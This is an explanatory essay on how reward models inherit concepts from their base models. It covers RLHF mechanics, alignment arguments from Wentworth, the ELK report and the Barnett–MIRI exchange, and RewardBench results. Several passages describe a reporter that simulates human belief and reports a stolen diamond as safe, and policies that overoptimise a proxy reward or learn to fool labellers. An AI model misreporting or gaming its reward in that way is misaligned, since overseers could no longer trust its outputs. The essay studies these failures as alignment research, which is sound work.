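# Do reward models inherit the concept understanding of the base models they are built on?

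## What a reward model takes from the language model it starts from

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how good the response is. Chatbot developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for "helpful" or "accurate", and people cannot grade the millions of responses that a training run produces. Instead, people compare a limited number of responses, and the developers fit a reward model to those comparisons and use its scores in place of further human judgement. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

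Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, called its base model. A language model is a network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and in the process it learns a good deal about grammar, facts and manners. Some base models are pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text. Others have also gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good replies. It is still an open question what a reward model inherits from its base model, and whether a richer base model makes for a better objective.

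### From predicting words to scoring answers

A language model's last layer turns the model's final internal state, a long list of numbers, into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with a scalar head, a far smaller layer that outputs one weighted sum of the internal state as the score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common arrangement, in which the head uses the internal state at the last token of the response, after the network has processed the whole exchange.

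The head is tiny and starts with random weights. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, began with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters and an internal state of 1,280 numbers. Their new head therefore needed about 1,280 weights, and everything else in the reward model came from GPT-2. They started from a language model because the reward model "needs to understand language". Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, give much the same reason for current practice. A useful score depends on understanding what the prompt means and whether the response suits it, and a large language model already has that understanding.

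Then comes training on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to one prompt, each pair with a label for the better response. The usual loss rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose the reward model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 0.5. From the difference of 1.5, the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a labeller prefers A. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeller's actual choice. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the labeller chose B, which had a probability of only 0.18, the loss is about 1.70. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, usually throughout the network and not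 just in the head.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. Hasanaliyev and colleagues point out that the arbitrary constant added to both scores can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself.

The loss also contains no term for *why* A was better. If A is more accurate than B, and also longer and more polite, then relying on any of these features lowers the loss on that pair. Across many pairs some features will predict the labels better than others, but several may do about equally well. Which of them the reward model ends up using then depends partly on which ones the base model already represents, and how readily training can get at them. This is the main route by which a base model can shape the learned objective even when the labels stay the same. (Some reward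 models skip the head and write out a verdict in words, but they too start from a language model.)

### How the score gets used

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The model's weights don't change, but the procedure is effectively a new policy, meaning the model or selection rule that produces the final responses. The larger n is, the more its responses differ from the original model's.

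The standard measure of the drift is the KL divergence. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable a response is under the new policy than under the old one, averaged over the new policy's responses. Many papers computed it for best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, which can never drift further than ln 2, about 0.69, however many samples are drawn. The formula is close when every response is so improbable that samples rarely repeat.

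In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy's weights do change. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score:

reward = score − β × log(probability under the new policy / probability under the original)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drift. Ziegler and colleagues said the penalty has several purposes, including keeping the policy within the range of responses where the reward model's scores are still valid.

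Small errors in the score matter because the ideal solution to this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(score/β) and then rescales. With β at 1, response A's 1.5-point advantage multiplies its odds against B by about 4.5. With β at 0.1, the factor is over three million. If a response is scored half a point too high, say for sounding confident, a β of 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 150, so an error that would barely change test results can come to dominate what the policy does.

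### How little the labels can teach

Preference datasets are small. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons to teach a writing style and 60,000 for summarisation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) released 64,832 comparisons of summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. One dataset in the experiments of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) holds about 77,000 pairs.

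A label that picks one of two responses carries at most one bit of information. All the labels in the dataset of Stiennon and colleagues would fit into about 8 kilobytes, while pretraining corpora run to hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, each of which the model is trained to predict. The network also processes the text of the responses during preference training, but the only target in the loss is which response won. Eight kilobytes of labels could not teach a network what a factual error is if it had no notion of one. Most of what a reward model can recognise must therefore come from its base model, and the labels mainly select among concepts it already has.

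Much larger datasets do not obviously make reward models less dependent on their base models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of tens of millions of preference pairs, too many for people to check. A pair keeps its existing label if the best current reward model predicts the same preference confidently enough, and a language model labels most of the rest. At that scale, the judgements of pretrained models influence a reward model through both its starting weights and its training labels.

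Measurements mostly fit this picture. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8%. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models of every size did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass that threshold, though the researchers note that this contradicted some of their other internal findings. A large base model may therefore have the right concept and still need a fair number of labels before the reward model's score depends on it.

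### Concepts, leanings and blind spots

"Inheritance" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A reward model may inherit the ability to recognise a concept. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in reference summaries. Their reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the original above the altered version 97.2% of the time, and the one with 1.3 billion did so 92.9% of the time. Hardly any of that skill can have come from the labels alone. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark, includes a similar test for factual errors. On 475 prompts, a reward model must score one accurate response above three inaccurate ones, some of which came from models told to include subtle mistakes.

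A reward model may also inherit a preference for some values over others. Christian and colleagues discuss two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. Each model scored every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The one built on Google's Gemma ranked variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama ranked "Freedom" highest. Neither answer is wrong, so an accuracy test would not detect this difference.

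A reward model may also inherit blind spots from its base model. Suppose a false belief is so common on the web that the base model treats it as fact. A reward model built on it has no internal signal that separates the true answer from the popular one, and if the labellers share the belief, the labels will not provide one either. Such a blind spot would be hard to find by comparing reward models with similar pretraining, because they would all have it.

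A reward model can also recognise a concept without rewarding it. Its internal state may clearly represent a factual error while its score hardly changes, because confident wrong answers were preferred in too many of the training comparisons. In that case, the reward model has inherited the base model's knowledge but learned the wrong objective.

Not every fault in a reward model comes from its base model. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was biased towards longer summaries. When a human edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the better version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. The bias could come from pretraining, from the mix of summaries in the training pairs, or from labellers who tended to pick the longer summary. Separating these causes requires changing the base model while holding the preference data fixed,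 or the reverse, and few experiments do this.

### Where intention can get lost

A finished model can fail to do what people intended for two reasons. The reward model's scores may not match the intention, or the policy may not match the scores, for instance because training stalls or never tries the best kind of response. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda for the field, calls the mismatch between reward model and policy the "reward-result gap". Inheritance from the base model mainly affects how well the scores match the intention. Studying this effect requires testing the reward model directly, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also recommends, because either problem could produce a disappointing policy.

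A reward model learns its scores from labellers, whose judgements can differ from what was intended. Ouyang and colleagues note that their labellers were not the users who wrote the prompts, so a labeller could read a request differently from how the user meant it. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers apparently checked for it as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers agreed with the hired labellers on only 46% of four-way comparisons of summaries, where guessing would give 25%. Starting from a richer base model does not change the labels. The resulting reward model might reproduce the labellers' shortcuts more exactly, or it might generalise past them to what the instructions asked for.

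### Three ways to measure a reward model

The most common measure of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, which is the share of unseen comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response that a reference standard marks as better. Guessing gives 50% on pairs and 25% on RewardBench 2, where each correct response comes with three wrong ones. When the standard is human opinion, the highest achievable accuracy can be low because people disagree. Reward models in the InstructGPT project predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Two training labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for higher accuracy.

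Out-of-distribution accuracy is the same calculation on material unlike the training data. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The smaller model matched the labellers' preferences 62.4% of the time and the larger one 66.5%, close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with each other. This measure gives better evidence about inheritance than accuracy on material like the training data, because the preference data contained no news articles, so whatever carried over had to rest on something more general than Reddit posts.

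Gold reward under optimisation measures what happens when a policy is trained to raise the learned score, called the proxy reward. The gold reward is a stand-in for true quality, used to check the proxy. Nobody observes the gold reward in real use, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) states in its setup. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of the human. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90% of these, then tracked both rewards as a policy optimised the proxy. Past some point, the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimisation.

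The three measures can disagree. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training a reward model scores only the policy's own responses to the training prompts, so accuracy on a benchmark of other prompts and other models' responses may mislead. In one case reported in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the policy's own training prompts predicted which reward model would yield the better policy much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with policy quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap". High accuracy on held-out pairs is thus fairly weak evidence that an objective will remain reliable once a policy optimises it.

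### More faithful, or only harder to catch

The 2018 agenda includes a hopeful argument that if a capable system has to learn high-level concepts close to what users care about, such as fairness or cooperation, then pointing to those concepts might take far less effort than teaching them from scratch. On this view, a richer base model brings the learned objective closer to what people intended. Alongside their own good results, Stiennon and colleagues warn that as systems become more capable, their mistakes "might be more difficult to spot" and the consequences more severe. A richer base model could remove the crude errors that labellers and benchmarks catch but leave the ones they miss.

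Rising accuracy on held-out pairs fits both accounts equally well. The accounts predict different results when the labels are wrong in a known way, when a policy is heavily optimized for high scores, and when several reward models share one base model and can be checked for the same mistakes.

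## Arguments for and against expecting a faithful objective from a richer base model

People debated whether richer base models give more faithful objectives well before anyone had much data. Wentworth (2020) made the most explicit hopeful case in *Alignment By Default*, estimating about a 10% chance that ordinary deep learning would achieve alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want) with no special research effort. Wentworth described a system trained in the same two stages as a reward model, first by pretraining and then on human feedback.

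### Natural abstractions

Good prediction doesn't guarantee a usable objective. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a group of people could predict anything they did, and it would contain their values in the same sense that their bodies do. But nobody could use those values as a target without first working out which patterns of molecules constitute them. For later training to target the values, the model also needs to encode them simply, as a compact pattern in its internal activity.

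Wentworth uses trees to explain why he expects such an encoding. A molecule-level simulation of a forest has no simple encoding of "tree" either, but neural networks trained only to predict often do, sometimes as a single neuron or a single direction in their internal activity. This happens across a range of architectures and datasets. He explains it by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it, and that comes out much the same whichever far-away thing one wants to predict. The exact positions of the molecules in a trunk don't qualify, because noise in the air between the tree and an observer drowns out their effects. A real network can't pass every detail forward through its layers, so it has to use summaries, and natural abstractions are the useful ones.

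This reasoning is less certain for values than for trees. Wentworth argued that "human" is a natural abstraction, as "tree" is, and that it includes information about human values, just as "tree" includes information about branching patterns. He estimated a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems ends up with a simple encoding of human values.

Reviewers on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, accepted parts of this. One agreed that different learners tend to find similar concepts, but thought the similarity depends on the learners' built-in biases as well as on the world. The same reviewer doubted that "human values" refers to anything worth maximising, since people use the phrase in contradictory ways and often for show. Wentworth replied that nearly everyone had missed a subtlety. He was fairly confident only that the *inputs* to human values (the trees, cars and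 people that humans care about) are natural abstractions. He was much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does.

This is a large concession for reward models, because a base model might have clean concepts of a factual error, an insult or a working program and still have no single concept of a good answer. The labels would then have to teach the reward model how much weight to give each feature.

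### The data-quality window

Human feedback is only a proxy for what people want. Wentworth made the unusual suggestion that poor data might help. If the network already has a simple encoding of human values, it can easily use that encoding to predict the labels fairly well. A model of how the labels were really made would predict them better, but if the labels are noisy enough, training may never find it. The system would then be using "an actual model of human values as a proxy for our proxy".

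This works only if the data is good enough to point to the intended concept but too poor to reveal the labelling process, and Wentworth allowed that no data might meet both conditions. He put the chance of success at 10–20% if values have a simple encoding. Multiplying that by the 70% chance of such an encoding gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure.

Some invented numbers show how the window works. Suppose training prefers whichever rule has the lowest total cost:

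total cost = cost of encoding the rule + number of pairs × average loss per pair

Both parts are measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose the intended concept predicts 90% of the labels. If it gives its favoured response a probability of 0.90 each time, its average loss is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325 nats. A model of the labellers also captures some of their habitual mistakes, so it predicts 92% of the labels and has a loss of 0.279 nats. Its loss is about 0.046 nats lower per pair, but it takes 1,000 more nats to encode, so its total is lower only after about 21,600 pairs.

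The range of dataset sizes that favors the intended concept also has a lower limit. Suppose a crude rule, "prefer the longer response", predicts 70% of the labels (a loss of 0.611 nats per pair) and takes only 50 nats to encode. If the intended concept takes 2,000 nats to encode, its total of encoding length and loss falls below the length rule's after about 6,800 pairs. The intended concept has the lowest total of any rule between 6,800 and 21,600 pairs.

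Random noise moves the window towards larger datasets. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, every rule predicts less well and the differences between rules shrink, so the window runs from about 21,400 to 77,300 pairs. A dataset of 60,000 pairs would then favour the intended concept, whereas without the extra noise it would favour the model of the labellers. Systematic mistakes have the opposite effect, because they give a model of the labellers more to predict.

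A stronger base model should make both rules easier to encode, since it already has more of the concepts needed to build them. This could widen the window, shift it or close it. The figures below for encoding difficulty are also invented, and the accuracies are the same as before.

| Base model | Cost of intended concept (nats) | Cost of labeller model (nats) | Window in which the intended concept is cheapest |
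|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,000 | 3,000 | 6,800 to 21,600 pairs |
| Stronger, both costs halved | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3,300 to 10,800 pairs |
| Stronger, mainly at representing the intended concept | 200 | 2,200 | 500 to 43,200 pairs |
| Stronger, mainly at predicting people | 1,000 | 900 | none |

So a richer base model's better grasp of what people want favors a faithful objective only if it makes the intended concept easier to learn relative to competing concepts.

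The calculation is too favourable to the hopeful case because it treats the model of the labellers as a single package. A reward model could instead start from the intended concept and add corrections one at a time. A small bonus for length might take 50 nats to encode and shorten the encoding of the labels by 0.01 nats per pair, so it would reduce the total length after 5,000 pairs. Ordinary training also has no explicit term for encoding length, so the formula is a proxy for the looser idea that training favours rules that are easy to reach from the starting weights.

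### Direct translators and human simulators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines the same choice from the pessimistic side. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people judge the forecasts. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture of it. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere to forecast the false picture, but the people who look at the forecast see only a safe diamond.

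The proposed remedy adds a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it stays honest on harder ones. A reward model has much the same structure, with a base model in place of the predictor and a score in place of the answer.

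Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator reads the predictor's internal state and puts the relevant part into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person would believe after seeing the same forecast. The two agree whenever the person is right. If the diamond is stolen but the camera still shows it in place, the direct translator reports a theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

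Training does not favour the direct translator. The two reporters have the same loss if the labels contain no mistakes, and the human simulator has a lower loss if they contain any, because it reproduces the mistakes. Better-informed labellers would help with more cases, but the human simulator could then imitate them, and the problem would remain in the cases they did not understand.

Christiano and colleagues also explain why a stronger predictor might make things worse. The complexity of a human simulator depends on the complexity of human beliefs, which stays fixed as the predictor improves. A direct translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's, and the gap between them may grow. For example, counting the people in a room would take a more elaborate translation if the predictor represented molecules instead of solid objects, and a still more elaborate one if it represented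 atoms or fields. They admit that this example isn't very realistic. Wentworth's idea of natural abstractions gives a reason to doubt that the gap will grow, since a network with limited capacity should keep a compact concept of a person however much else it learns.

They saw more promise in penalising computation. A direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, whereas a human simulator has to infer a belief from the camera picture. But this advantage may be small for a reward model. Its base model learned by predicting human-written text, including people's mistaken opinions, so it may already do much of the computation needed to simulate human judgement.

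The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a similar exchange over a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among situations a person would find plausible.

All of this is worst-case reasoning. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that succeeds regardless of how the predictor works internally, so they would reject a method if they found one coherent way it could fail. They found it plausible at first sight that training would produce a direct translator, and said it wasn't obvious which reporter would result.

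### Does a usable value function change much?

By 2023, people could ask a language model moral questions and read its answers. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should change minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for the view that alignment is extremely hard. Three MIRI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, replied in the comments.

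Barnett's argument was about the narrow problem of writing down an explicit function that rates outcomes roughly as people would. He did not accuse MIRI of expecting AI systems to misunderstand people. A system could understand people without providing such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave sensible answers when asked which outcomes were good, and Barnett expected its successors to serve as a value function about as good as human judgement. He did not claim that GPT-4 *cared* about the outcomes it rated highly.

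Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to "predict what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down", which is almost exactly the task of a reward model. He thinks the hard part is getting a chosen target into a system's preferences, and that the complexity of human values matters because it makes that target harder to hit. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the device if anyone could build it but were never the main obstacle.

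Bensinger explained the asymmetry by arguing that reality "bites back" against false beliefs, because a system that reasons badly about one subject will tend to fail at others. Nothing similar corrects wrong preferences, and a system that has acquired half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the rest. He also compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which also takes very few instructions, though nobody thinks it solves alignment. Another commenter found the comparison unfair because a language model built into an AI system, unlike a person on the phone, could share the system's context and keep up with it.

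The commenter 1a3orn objected that training can also correct wrong preferences if developers include preferences in the loss. Preference training does this, but the correction comes from the labels, so it pushes a reward model towards the labellers' judgements, including the mistaken ones. The objection answers Bensinger's point about missing pressure but does not address the human simulator.

Soares argued that the hard part of specifying values was "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", not handling everyday moral questions. He didn't think ordinary people could do that directly either, or in a form fit to hand to a superintelligent optimiser. He thought careful people might manage it indirectly, by having the system work out what they would want on reflection. But he expected small flaws in a language model's representation of human reflection to compound into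 large differences in the outcome.

Barnett replied by quoting a claim from an older MIRI-linked text that a function from a physical description of the universe to its true value would probably solve "the whole problem". He read this as evidence that MIRI had once thought such a function both important and hard to get. Even after Barnett clarified his claim, Bensinger didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of alignment. Barnett argued against Soares that if ordinary people can't identify what is worth optimising, then either nobody can or only extraordinary people can, which he considered an unreasonable standard. A year later, he regretted some careless wording but kept his main point. He restated it in terms of behaviour, saying that language models usually do what users mean, whereas much of the earlier writing had imagined systems that would pursue a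 badly worded goal to a disastrous extreme.

The disagreement over standards matters more here than the historical one. A reward model is a fair test of both positions because it is an explicit value function that developers connect to an optimiser. Barnett's evidence is about how well a model judges ordinary cases. Good answers in those cases can't rule out Soares's objection, which is about what happens when a powerful search looks for the cases the model judges worst.

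### Where the argument has moved since

Yudkowsky and Wentworth returned to natural abstractions in 2024. Yudkowsky now expected some overlap between an AI system's concepts and human ones for concepts used to predict the natural world, such as that of an electron. He expected larger differences for concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own make-up, including human values. Wentworth replied more fully around the end of 2025 that such a concept might still be the natural one for *predicting* people, even if an AI system used it quite differently than people do.

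Wentworth had also told Yudkowsky that he did not expect machine-learning training to reliably point an AI system in any direction its builders intend. He hoped instead to use the concepts inside a network in other ways. His view is compatible with natural abstraction, but it gives little reason to trust the labelling stage, where a reward model gets its objective.

*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025) takes a middle position. Image classifiers can be fooled by deliberately altered pictures that would never fool a person, yet they may be reliable enough for real use, even outside their training conditions. AI systems with unfamiliar motivations might be adequate in the same way, but the essay calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this for systems smarter than people. For reward models, the comparison suggests that a score needn't rest on exactly the human concept, as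 long as nobody optimises against it too hard.

### What each view predicts

None of these writers predicted the results of reward-model experiments, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments. The Wentworth column describes the case where alignment by default succeeds, which he thought unlikely.

| Test | Wentworth's hopeful case | Human simulator, from Christiano and colleagues | Barnett | Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger |
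|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen labels | Rises with a richer base model, then stops short of the labellers' habitual mistakes | Rises until nothing predictable about the labellers is left | Approaches human level | Becomes high, which shows little about the objective |
| Heavy optimisation | True quality keeps rising for longer | Responses improve at first, then increasingly exploit what labellers can't see | Results stay close to what people meant, at least for present-day systems | Small flaws grow into large ones as the optimiser gets stronger |
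| Systematically wrong labels | Scores side with the intended answer until the labels are numerous enough to reveal the pattern | Scores reproduce the mistakes, more exactly with a richer base model | No clear prediction, though a sound judgement should be available on request | Correct knowledge in the base model does not prevent a wrong preference |
| Detection of errors | Fewer errors, but no built-in way to confirm success | Errors collect where human checks also fail | People can find many errors by asking about outcomes | Ordinary tests miss the failures that matter most |

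Higher test accuracy can even indicate a less faithful reward model. In the worked example, the intended concept predicts 90% of labels and the model of the labellers predicts 92%, so a developer who picked the more accurate reward model would pick the one that had learned to predict the labellers instead of the intended concept.

Deliberately wrong labels are more informative, because the experimenter knows the intended answer and can see whether the scores follow it or the labels. Weak-to-strong experiments use this approach, with a weaker model supplying the flawed labels. A single result would not settle the question, because even if the hopeful case is right, the reward model will follow the wrong labels once there are enough of them. It would be more useful to measure how many wrong labels it takes to pull a reward model away from the intended answer, and whether that number rises or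 falls as the base model gets richer.

Tests of heavy optimisation need a standard of quality that doesn't share the labellers' weaknesses. If the gold reward comes from the same labellers, or from a model trained on their judgements, a policy that has learned to fool them will appear successful.

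## Accuracy on test comparisons across base models

Accuracy on unseen comparisons can show which abilities pass from the base model to the reward model and how much depends on the labels, but it can't be used to settle whether the hopeful or the pessimistic arguments are right. Researchers usually train several base models on the same preference data and test each resulting reward model on the same pairs.

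Researchers have varied size in this way since at least 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues compared their seven reward models for summaries. A year later, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues enriched the base model by training it on forum posts with readers' votes before training it on human comparisons. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WorldPM* that this extra stage reduced the number of human comparisons needed, but that Askell and colleagues had only about 5,000 comparisons and tested on material like the training data.

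### Two benchmarks

Most of the newer results use RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, or its successor. The original has 2,985 pairs of responses in four categories. Chat has easy conversational pairs, Chat Hard has pairs where the worse response has a subtle flaw, Safety tests refusals, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code. The overall score is the average accuracy across the four categories.

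RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unpublished questions that people asked chatbots. Besides factuality, it covers mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A sixth category, Ties, asks questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the scores of two right answers, such as red and green, should differ less than the scores of a right answer and a wrong one. Malik and colleagues found that leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

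### Forty base models and one small dataset

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) turned 40 instruction-tuned chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, into reward models. They trained each model on HelpSteer2, a set of only about 7,000 comparisons, and searched for its best learning rate separately.

They trained two versions of each model, one with the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons and one with regression. HelpSteer2 also has human ratings of each response for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. The regression version learned to predict these ratings, and a weighted sum of its predictions served as the score.

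At the end of 2024, more than half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench were built on a version of Meta's Llama 3. Ahrabian and colleagues treated Llama as the default and compared it with other base models in the same size band. In every band, some other model beat Llama, by 3 to 14 percentage points. The most reliable alternatives were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2. The table gives RewardBench scores for some of the 40 models. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

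| Base model (instruction-tuned) | Bradley-Terry | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 61.6 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70.5 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.1 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.6 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.9 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Falcon3-1B | 54.8 | 53.9 |
| Falcon3-7B | 58.1 | 82.7 |
| Falcon3-10B | 57.7 | 85.9 |

Larger models in a family are usually more accurate, but family can matter more than size. The Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters beat the Llama model with 3 billion under both losses.

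I find the Falcon rows the most informative.

RewardBench scores rise from near chance to 85.9 as the base model grows when the reward models are trained on ratings, but never exceed 59 when they are trained on comparisons of largely the same responses. Falcon3-10B must have the concepts that RewardBench tests, since its reward model could use them after training on ratings, but training on 7,000 pairwise labels did not tie its score to them. Ahrabian and colleagues generally saw more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss, and a smaller gap between the two methods for the strongest base models. A richer base model therefore often makes it easier to train a reward model to use the right concept with few labels, though Falcon3-10B is a clear exception.

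Some ordinary capability tests help predict which base model will make a good reward model. Across the 40 models, scores on several of the 33 benchmarks the researchers collected had a correlation of 0.8 or more with the RewardBench score. The best single predictor was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples designed to fool language models. But the top five models on a capability test often weren't the top five reward models.

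A fitted formula combining several predictors did better, improving the overlap with the true top five to ten by 18% on average. It used two coding tests, a test of recognising toxic language, a test of following instructions, and the number of parameters. As Ahrabian and colleagues point out, these predictors closely match RewardBench's own categories. So the reward models seem to inherit particular skills, which a single quantity called "understanding" would describe poorly.

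Pretraining data seems to matter too. Ahrabian and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to a million documents from code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and StackExchange. Adding these measurements to the formula cut its average error from 3.2% to 1.7%. With only 40 models and about ten predictors, some of that improvement could be overfitting.

### What instruction tuning adds

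A chat model usually goes through several training stages after pretraining, and a developer can build a reward model from the model produced at any stage. The Tulu 3 project started from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and released a model from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains on example replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and a last stage of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program verifies as correct. Meta trained its own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the same pretrained model with a different training process.

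| Starting point | RewardBench, regression (Ahrabian and colleagues) | RewardBench, Bradley-Terry (Ahrabian and colleagues) | RewardBench 2, Bradley-Terry (Malik and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9 | not reported | 64.9 |
| Tulu after supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | 81.6 | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 58.8 | 68.7 |
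| Meta's Instruct model | 83.2 | 68.7 | 72.8 |

Both groups found that starting from any instruction-tuned model gives higher accuracy than starting from the pretrained one. They seem to disagree about which starting model is best. Ahrabian and colleagues emphasise the regression results, where the supervised fine-tuned model scores highest and models from later stages score up to four points lower. Malik and colleagues found that Meta's Instruct model was well ahead and that the Tulu stages barely differed.

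Much of the disagreement comes from the training loss. With Bradley-Terry training, Ahrabian and colleagues also got their best result in this lineage from Meta's model, which scored 6.6 points higher than the supervised Tulu model. With regression, the order reverses, but the one-point gap is too small to support a ranking.

The rest has to do with what the benchmarks contain. In Malik and colleagues' results, Meta's model leads the supervised Tulu model by 4.6 points on average, and more than half of that lead comes from the Ties category, which the original RewardBench lacks. The average is also flat across the Tulu stages because gains and losses in different categories cancel out. From supervised fine-tuning to the final model, factuality rose from 73.3 to 76.4 and mathematics from 57.9 to 61.7, while safety fell from 89.8 to 86.4 and staying on topic from 88.9 to 84.8. Ahrabian and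 colleagues saw a smaller fall in safety and a large one in reasoning. Code makes up 69% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs, so a final stage aimed at mathematics might not help in that category. The studies also used different amounts of training data, with Malik and colleagues training on about 350,000 pairs.

Category scores on RewardBench 2 give some idea of which training stage supplied which ability. The reward model built on Meta's Instruct version of Llama scored about the same in mathematics as the one built on the pretrained version (61.7 against 61.2) and slightly higher in factuality (74.3 against 72.0). It scored much higher on Ties (76.4 against 54.1) and higher on safety (89.6 against 82.7). Pretraining had apparently supplied most of the mathematical and factual judgement, and instruction tuning added more of the conventions of a good reply. The pattern was different for Qwen2.5-7B,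 where instruction tuning raised factuality by almost five points and lowered safety by more than three.

Mathematics is the clearest case of an inherited skill. The reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.6, above the 69.9 of one built on Llama 70B Instruct with the same preference data. Qwen's models are strong at mathematics, and no choice of preference data consistently affected scores in this category.

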